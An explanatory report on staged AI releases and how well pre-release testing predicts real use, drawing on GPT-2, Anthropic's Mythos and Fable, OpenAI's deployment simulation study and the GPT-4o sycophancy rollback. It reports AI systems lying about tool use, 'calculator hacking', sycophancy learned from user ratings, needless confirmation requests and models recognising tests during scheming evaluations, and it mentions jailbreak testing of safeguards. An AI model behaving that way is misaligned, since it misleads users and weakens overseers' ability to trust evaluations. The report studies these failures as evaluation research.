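OpenAI also could not undo a stage. If spammers had taken up the August model, OpenAI could have withheld the full one, but people would have kept the copies they had already downloaded. By November other groups had published larger models anyway, and OpenAI finished its plan partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

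### Three claims about learning from use

In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer its next model, GPT-3, through an online interface instead of as a download. This let the company see what customers did and cut off their access. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* says that the next two years of use gave the company insights it could not have gained otherwise. OpenAI developed this into a general argument in two statements in 2023 and another in March 2025. The argument combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

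One claim is that **use reveals risks that laboratories miss**. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. One could test the claim by listing the harms found after release and checking which of them the developer had foreseen. A harm found in use supports the claim only if a reasonable test would have missed it; otherwise the testing may just have been rushed. How much use was needed also matters. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported failures that its tests had missed in a long-running model, and limited use by its own staff had been enough to expose them.

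OpenAI also claims that **society needs time to adapt**. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) lets people try these systems, adjust the economy and write regulations while the stakes are relatively low. OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Testing the claim requires evidence of whether institutions change between releases, and how long they take. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November, less than one school year later. Researchers would also need to know whether early releases spur rivals to move faster, since that could leave society with less time overall. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment.

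The remaining claim is that **lessons from one model make the next one safer**. Developers could test this directly by applying safeguards developed on one model to its successor and counting how many of the old problems return. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI called lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for future ones. Such lessons may well hold for a slightly better model but fail for a much more capable one.

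One of these claims can be true while another is false. Schools may need time to adjust to chatbots even if the chatbots' logs don't help anyone control a more capable system. All three claims are also reasons to release products, which is how OpenAI makes money. That financial interest is a good reason to ask for the evidence, though it doesn't make the claims wrong.

### Was GPT-2 a mistake or the first example?

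The 2025 statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, bases the argument on a view of how AI progresses. OpenAI said it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. In this "discontinuous" world, developers can only practice for AGI's arrival, so they treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, as OpenAI said it did with GPT-2. It now sees AGI as one point in a "continuous" series of increasingly useful systems, where developers make each system safe by learning from the one before.

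Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had helped write the 2019 announcement, disputed this history. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025), he said the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He feared that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone worried about a model would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to delay it.

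Brundage seems right about the motive. The 2019 GPT-2 announcement is about spam and fake news, and it contains nothing about a leap to AGI. His account of the method matches events less closely, because in February OpenAI withheld the full model and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" only in May, a change that MIT Technology Review described at the time as a revised stance.

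This disagreement matters for current release decisions. If caution over GPT-2 was an error based on a mistaken theory, developers have a reason to release models until someone proves they are dangerous. If it was an early stage of iterative deployment, holding a model back for a while is a normal part of the method.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described a different problem to Nolan. He said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be that similar. Even if progress in the laboratory were smooth, the public would experience a jump if the developer released only every tenth version.

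### Mythos for some, Fable for everyone

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws that software makers did not know about, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. These organizations were to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days and planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

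Some people online compared Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public with GPT-2 and wondered whether it was marketing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*. But Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, because Mythos Preview had found flaws that programmers then had to patch, while OpenAI was forecasting what propagandists might do.

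Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the partners in the first stage had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that checking, reporting and patching them had become the slow part of the work. In response, the company decided to shift its support toward patching. It also invited about 150 more organizations, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare that had few members in the first group. It said that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a public release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

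One week later, Anthropic released a public version and said that its safeguards were now robust enough. Perhaps it had finished the decisive tests that week, or had worded the earlier statement cautiously. But it had never said what result would be good enough, so outsiders could not tell what had changed.

The public version, Fable 5, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic expected Opus 4.8 to take over in fewer than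 5 percent of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would catch some harmless questions.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past the safeguards) and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it keeps 30 days of traffic to spot attacks.

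Anthropic gave vetted security teams Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards. It planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. A US government directive soon forced the company to suspend both models for a time. Anthropic has continued to vary the safeguards by user in later models. In October it divided its program for security professionals into three tiers of access, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as one underlying model. The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly for ordinary users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent.

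### Other developers

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026 and then set up three levels of access for security work. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for code that exploits a publicly known flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered as a preview to a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure, will do both. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and mainly trained it to refuse less. OpenAI called the preview part of "an iterative deployment process".

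Security tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The public therefore already had access, with OpenAI's safeguards, to a model similarly capable to the one Anthropic was holding back. Each company could learn from restricting its own model, but neither could decide alone how much time defenders would get.

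Meta relies more on testing before release. It ran thousands of scenarios on its Muse Spark model before and after adding safeguards, then used automated systems to watch live traffic because, as it wrote in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), "no evaluation is exhaustive". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its risk thresholds on catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta applies the same standards to open-weight and hosted models, but it can watch live traffic only on the hosted ones.

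Google has released models to some groups of users before others. It announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, gave it first to selected customers, developers and safety experts, and opened it to the public two months later.

### What each kind of staging can teach

Developers can widen a release by admitting more users or different kinds of users, letting the model do more, or sharing its weights (the model's parameters). GPT-2's four sizes were a crude way of limiting what the model could do.

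**Adding users** helps a developer find rare failures. The earlier calculation implies that a developer needs about 3/*p* conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in a fraction *p* of them. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is about three million conversations. If a trial of 30,000 conversations produces no failures, the rate is probably below about 1 in 10,000, but a service with 100 million daily conversations could still have up to 10,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that later users behave like the early ones, who are often enthusiasts.

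**Choosing the kind of user** can help a developer learn more from each person. Glasswing's security teams knew what a serious flaw looked like and had strong reasons to report it. But a bank's security team can't show how a criminal or a beginner would use the model. The developer also chooses the testers, who may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them instead.

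A developer that **limits what the model may do** learns mostly about its own safeguards. Anthropic can count how often Fable's classifiers block harmless chemistry questions, and study how people try to get around them. It can't learn from Fable how much damage the same people would do with an unrestricted model, because the classifiers are meant to block harmful uses.

**Releasing the weights** lets outsiders examine and modify a model in ways its developer never considered, but the developer can't log how people use their copies or take the model back. A plan to release the weights later can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper suggests that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes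 years. A developer can learn some of the same things more safely by first sharing the weights with a few researchers under a legal agreement, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

### Compared with an adaptive environmental plan

AI developers can monitor their models much more easily than agencies could count deer in Wyoming, because they can record every request to a hosted model. They can also tighten a classifier in days. Developers use what they find, too. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company's risk assessments draw on other deployed models and on monitoring after release.

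Developers could also experiment, as Walters wanted fisheries managers to do. Halving a salmon catch means several poor seasons for the crews, while giving two versions of a classifier to similar groups of users costs very little. Software companies constantly run such trials to improve their products, but developers published no such experiment on harm with the releases above.

Baseline data are usually missing too. OpenAI reported no strong evidence that people had misused GPT-2, but it had no count of how much machine-written spam or propaganda existed beforehand, so it could easily have missed a moderate rise. Developers also don't usually publish a forecast of what each stage will show. Without one, they can explain almost any result afterward as roughly what they expected.

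The most important gap is in the triggers, meaning the conditions that would make a developer change course after release. Developers do set some conditions in advance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. But OpenAI can measure capability before release, so this condition is part of up-front assessment. An adaptive plan would also specify what the developer will do if things go badly afterward, for instance that it will close a tier of access if attackers get past its safeguards a certain number of times in a month. Developers' published commitments are much looser. In 2019 OpenAI said that misuse of the August model could change its plans for the full one, but did not say how much misuse that would take. In 2023 it said it would significantly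 change its approach if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but did not say how anyone would recognize such a shift.

The developer also keeps the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The company's leaders can reject the recommendations, much as the managers in the delta smelt plan could refuse to reduce pumping.

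## How well does study before release predict what happens?

Environmental agencies have made forecasts for decades, and a few researchers have compared them with what happened. The agencies usually identified the right effects, but often described them so vaguely that almost any result would have fitted. Drug regulators demand much stronger evidence, yet about a third of new drugs later need a serious safety warning or similar action. In 2026 OpenAI published a test of its forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave. The forecasts were good at predicting the direction of large changes, but overall they were no better than assuming that nothing would change.

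### Checking old impact statements

US federal agencies wrote 10,475 environmental impact statements in the decade after NEPA became law. Paul Culhane, a political scientist, studied how accurate such statements were with Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher, and described the results in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). They drew a random sample of 150 statements filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 whose projects had gone ahead, preferably at least five years earlier. The projects included dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing.

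The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter included a number, and only one included a numerical probability. In a typical example, the statement for an apartment complex in St. Paul, Minnesota, forecast that the schools had "sufficient capacity" for the new children. Culhane noted that this forecast would have been correct whether enrollment at the local school fell or doubled.

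The team compared 239 impacts with the forecasts. In 65 cases the forecast was close, and in 64 the result fell within the range of a vague forecast. Only 15 results clearly contradicted the agency's forecast. Most of the others were in between, for example because the effect was noticeably larger or smaller than forecast. Culhane concluded that the forecasts were "not inaccurate", a deliberate double negative.

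One of the 15 concerned a shipping channel near Boston. The Army Corps of Engineers deepened it for larger tankers and justified the cost by the expected savings on shipping. But the power station that had been the main customer for large tankers closed at about the same time. The number of deep-draft ships fell from 30 to 50 a year to 15 to 25. The Corps had dug the channel as planned, but its forecast depended on other people's decisions.

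Agencies were better at forecasting their own behavior. Their promises to reduce harm scored highest for accuracy, and forecasts about controversial effects scored lowest. Economic forecasts were somewhat less accurate than physical, biological or social ones.

Culhane's team found only three effects that nobody had anticipated, and five more that the agencies had badly understated. This is encouraging for up-front assessment, but the search relied heavily on 120 interviews with people who knew the projects, and they could report only effects they had noticed. The team found adequate numerical data for only 53 percent of the impacts. Biological data were especially scarce, although protecting wildlife was one of the reasons for writing the environmental impact statements.

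A later British audit had similar results. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects and could not check 377 of them, mainly because the data were missing or the prediction was vague. Of the 488 they could check, 383 were accurate or nearly so, which is 78 percent of the checkable predictions but only 44 percent of the total. They also found six impacts that nobody had predicted.

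Ralf Buckley's *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (1991) covered only numerical, testable predictions. Their average accuracy was 44 percent. It was 33 percent where the impact turned out worse than predicted and 53 percent in the other cases.

More recent audits have looked at promised benefits. *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) covers 27 mines that British Columbia approved after environmental assessment and that were due to open by 2022. Thirteen had never operated. Where enough data existed, production was 77 percent below forecast, employment 82 percent below and tax revenue 100 percent below. These figures combine poor performance with delay, because the auditors counted a late mine as producing nothing until it opened and ignored anything it produced after its forecast closing date. But officials had approved the mines partly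 because of benefits expected in those years. Collard and Dempsey (2026), in *What happened in the end vs what was predicted?*, add that mining companies forecast steady output, but mines close temporarily when commodity prices fall.

According to CCLI's *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia’s Mining Sector* (2025), no government agency in the province systematically checks whether mines deliver the benefits forecast for them. Like a mining company, an AI developer that justifies a release by its expected benefits has an incentive to be optimistic, and usually nobody checks its forecast either.

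### What drug trials miss

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects at least two well-controlled trials before it approves a drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. These trials are closer to real use than most AI tests because patients take the drug and doctors record what happens to them.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured what this process misses in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017). They followed 222 new drugs for a median of almost 12 years. The FDA later took significant safety action on 71 of them, or 32 percent. It usually added a boxed warning (the most prominent warning on a drug's label) or issued a safety notice to doctors and the public. Companies withdrew three of the drugs for safety reasons.

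Few of the drugs that passed the trials were later withdrawn as too dangerous, but many had risks that doctors needed to know about and the trials had missed. The first safety action came a median of 4.2 years after approval. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in seven months, so an AI developer could replace a model several times before a problem this slow to appear was noticed.

Drugs approved on weaker evidence seem to need more correction later. The FDA's accelerated approval lets some drugs for serious diseases onto the market before trials have confirmed that they help patients. Of 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020, 36 later had some safety action, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. That count includes ordinary label additions, which Downing's count left out. Only six of the 52 got a new boxed warning,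 and companies withdrew two for safety reasons.

### Three weaknesses of AI tests

Before releasing a model, developers mostly test it on prompts that someone wrote or selected because they were difficult or dangerous. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes three problems with this kind of testing.

The tests have narrow coverage because somebody has to think of a kind of misbehavior before writing a test for it. GPT-5.1, for example, developed a habit that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which it used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. Few people would have thought to test for that. Testing a model alone can also miss failures in how it works with the search tools, databases and other software in a product, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*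 (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out.

The prompts are also unrepresentative of ordinary use. OpenAI's regular Challenging Prompts test uses real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.2 produced harassing content in response to 19 percent of the relevant prompts, but in about 0.06 percent of its replies to actual users. A difficult test is useful for comparing how models handle hard prompts, but a better score does not necessarily mean less harm in use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate for sexual content on this test fell from 6.6 to 3.9 percent, while the rate in replies to users rose by about two-thirds.

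The third problem is **evaluation awareness**, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers designed that behavior, but a model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

For one of the study's measures of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, the researchers had another copy of the model judge whether transcripts came from tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests. It also mistook 5.4 percent of real conversations for tests, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for homework help. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

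A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested when no one asks, so the researchers also searched its reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 27 percent of tests designed to reveal scheming (pursuing hidden goals against its developers' wishes), compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. It reasoned about how it was being monitored or graded in 62 percent of the scheming tests and 0.12 percent of real conversations.

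An AI monitor that read GPT-5.2's reasoning judged that thoughts about being tested influenced the model's decisions much more in these tests than in real use. This is suggestive, but it doesn't establish how the model would have acted if it had believed the situation was real. To find out, researchers would need to compare cases that differ only in whether the model suspects a test.

### How deployment simulation works

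OpenAI proposes to remedy this by replaying old conversations using the new model. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to plan a holiday, and then asked it to check the train times. The researchers keep the conversation up to that second request, delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write its own. If GPT-5.4 invents a timetable and says it looked one up, they have found a lie in a situation a real user created.

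The full procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of user messages from a recent model's conversations, after software has removed identifying information. They keep everything that came before each message and discard everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. The researchers fix a set of instructions for grading each known kind. An AI grader applies them, and the share of replies that fail becomes the forecast.
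5. If OpenAI releases the model, the same grader checks a sample of real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. In the main test, the researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would commit 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as encouraging self-harm or claiming to have finished work it had not done. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

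Unusually for an AI developer, OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, on March 6, 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before the researchers had looked at the results. The figures below measure the accuracy of the later forecasts, which OpenAI did not have when it decided to release the model.

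### What it got right and wrong

The simulation did best at predicting whether prohibited content would become more or less common. Across the three forecasts, the real rate of some type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts, the older test, in 7. Nine of the 13 cases came from the forecasts made after the fact. Three of the six mistakes by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, for which every model had a failure rate of zero on that test, so it could not show a change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

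Its forecasts of exact rates were more mixed. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, which means forecasting 15 cases, or about 7, when the true number is 10. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much better than this and some were much worse:

| Behavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
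|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating facts it believes false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The simulation also suggested that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate. A developer relying on that forecast could have decided that it no longer needed a safeguard against calculator hacking.

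The researchers also compared the simulation with a simple forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual results. If a behavior occurs *K* times in *N* replies, a forecast rate *p* scores −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*, and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score. Its large gain on lying about tools almost exactly canceled its loss on false facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

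Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made the simple forecast hard to beat. The simulation did better than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a fair defense, since large changes matter most. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so a developer can't trust the simulation only in those.

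The comparison with Challenging Prompts was more favorable but still not decisive. The simulation gave better estimates of the GPT-5.4 rates in 6 of the 9 categories that both methods covered. With the forecasts that OpenAI registered before release, its estimates were better in 7 of the 9, but its average advantage could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

Most of the largest errors seem fixable. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from those in real use, so part of the problem was in the simulation. They suspect they had generated the replies with different software from the live service, and have since corrected this. They estimate that a perfect copy of the live service would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

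GPT-5.2 also classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1 percent compared with 5.4 percent). However, ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to sabotage its developer. To study sabotage, researchers still have to invent a situation, and the model may recognize it as invented.

### Where the simulation stops

The simulation produces only one reply in each conversation, so it misses cases where a user gradually changes the model's behavior by arguing with it for an hour. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments do not rule out harms that build up over weeks.

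The researchers also included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and software built on OpenAI's models. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat, although the researchers did not measure whether such people did.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, which on a large service could still mean hundreds of failures a day. New kinds of misbehavior are even harder to detect. Even with 700,000 real conversations to audit after release, the researchers could rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and only by assuming that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. The audit of simulated conversations would have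 caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is one example, and the behavior was fairly common. The graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, so they would miss more if future models hid their intentions.

Agents, which carry out tasks by using software, are also difficult to test safely before release. An agent may edit files or send messages hundreds of times during one task, and letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the software's responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff.

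At first the imitation was poor. When a third model was asked to identify the real session in a pair, it picked the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past responses and read-only access to some online services. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing. Simulated misbehavior rates for GPT-5.4 were also similar to the real ones. The study includes a forecast for its successor, GPT-5.5, but does not check it against later use.

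### The two approaches need each other

Deployment simulation is a form of assessment before release, but it works only because OpenAI had already released similar models and kept the conversations. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was based on what people had asked GPT-5.2, and nobody had such records before the first chatbot reached the public.

This supports part of OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, since one release did help the company predict how the next would behave. But it supports small steps more than large ones, because old conversations contain only what people thought worth asking an old model. If a new model can run a laboratory, its users will ask for things nobody asked its predecessor. The researchers warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden change in what models can do.

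Forecasts also help with monitoring after release. For the typical category of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. A developer that only watched the rates could easily mistake a bad week for a bad model, or the reverse. Choosing the measurements and making a forecast beforehand gives the developer something to compare the results with.

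Outside assessors are at a disadvantage because the best records of conversations are private. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers created in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64 percent of the time. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check, and newer conversations would improve it. The check still depends on earlier deployment, because WildChat consists of conversations with a model that had already been released.

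### Effects that no model test measures

All of these methods examine what a model writes or does. Suppose a model drafts a contract perfectly for a law firm. A grader would find nothing wrong with the draft, but if thousands of firms then hire fewer trainees, the effect on young lawyers could be large and would not appear in any of the model's replies.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of the model, of the system in which people use it, and of its spread through society. For example, speech recognition makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and a tester can measure this directly. If a court uses the software for its transcripts, those mistakes may affect a judge's decision, so someone has to study the court as well. To learn whether such systems make access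 to justice less equal across a country, researchers would need to know which courts use them and follow the results for years. Studying effects on wages and the quality of schools would require similar work.

A developer could forecast these effects, as agencies do in environmental impact statements. It might record how many junior lawyers firms were hiring before the release and predict the number two years later. The Boston channel and the mines of British Columbia suggest that such forecasts would often be wrong, because hiring depends on employers and customers whom the developer does not control. Culhane defended impact statements even when their forecasts were vague or mistaken, arguing that agencies had to think about the consequences and let outsiders question them. A numerical forecast of legal hiring would also let people check whether it was right.

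## What has real use revealed that testing missed?

Real use has exposed serious problems that developers' tests missed. In the four cases below, OpenAI had usually thought of the general problem but either underestimated it or released the model without testing for it. In one case, a small public trial gave false reassurance. In another, OpenAI's own staff ran into the problem before release.

These cases cannot show how often monitoring succeeds, because they include only problems that someone noticed. Most of the details come from OpenAI, which cites such episodes as reasons for iterative deployment.

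### Spam instead of propaganda

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it was particularly worried about influence operations, in which governments or political groups spread misleading content. It began with a private trial, reviewed what customers wanted to build and limited the length of the text they could generate. The length limit seemed sensible because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand.

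Over the next two years, OpenAI caught and stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3, many of them for other purposes. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) cites spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had designed its rules and detection tools around the dangers it expected, such as political disinformation and malware, and it was slow to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy. In a pilot study of longer texts, OpenAI found that length limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater risk.

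OpenAI also found that academic tests often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some measured something narrow, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions, although customers were asking GPT-3 to write. The company built its own classifiers for content such as harassment and self-harm, then used them to filter the training data for later models. This is decent evidence that lessons from one model can help with the next.

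OpenAI had already listed spam among its fears about GPT-2 in 2019. By its own account, though, the company had either not anticipated these kinds of misuse or not expected them to be so common. A laboratory test could hardly have shown how common they would be, because that depended on what thousands of strangers wanted to do. A smaller release would have helped only in part. The pilot was enough to show that the length limit did little, but few spammers are likely to take part in a private trial.

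Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much harm the misuse did before the company caught it. OpenAI did not publish how long each kind of misuse had gone on or how many people it had affected, and its count of "hundreds" of actors includes only those it caught.

### The update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

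OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed four kinds of checks:

- Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and the quality of conversation. The results were generally good, but none of the tests that decided a launch tracked sycophancy.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and also with questions about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
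- Experienced staff chatted with the model. Some said it felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style.
- A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different groups. OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences and how much they used it. They seemed to like it.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on it.

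OpenAI gave more weight to users' enthusiasm than to its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The company monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterward, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to have volunteers try some models before release, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

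This case is weak evidence that laboratories could not have found the problem. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it. In a simple test, testers could have shown the model the same bad business plan twice, once as the user's life's ambition and once as a stranger's idea, and compared its answers. Deployment simulation might also have caught the change if a grader had been looking for flattery.

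Releasing the update to a small group first would not have helped, because OpenAI had already done that and drawn the wrong conclusion. A larger trial would only have made the company more confident that users liked the update. It needed to measure something else, such as whether the model still disagreed with people who were wrong.

Monitoring limited the damage. OpenAI replaced the update within about five days of starting the rollout, which it could do because it hosted the model and still had the old version. (Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether was harder later, because many users protested.) But five days is a long time for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI did not estimate how many people had acted on bad advice.

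### Users in crisis

The rollback did not solve the more serious problem. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update. In August his parents filed the first wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI, according to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026). They allege that GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

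OpenAI had long tested how its models responded to suicide and self-harm. But on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. It also said that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block a reply. A test with one question and one graded answer can't reveal the breakdown in long conversations.

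One week later the company said it was starting to send some conversations that showed acute distress to models that reason before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). On October 3 it updated ChatGPT's default model. Then, on October 27, it published estimates of how many users showed signs of trouble, along with results from new tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. The test scores below are the percentages of replies that met OpenAI's standards:

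| Sign of trouble | Users in a given week | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
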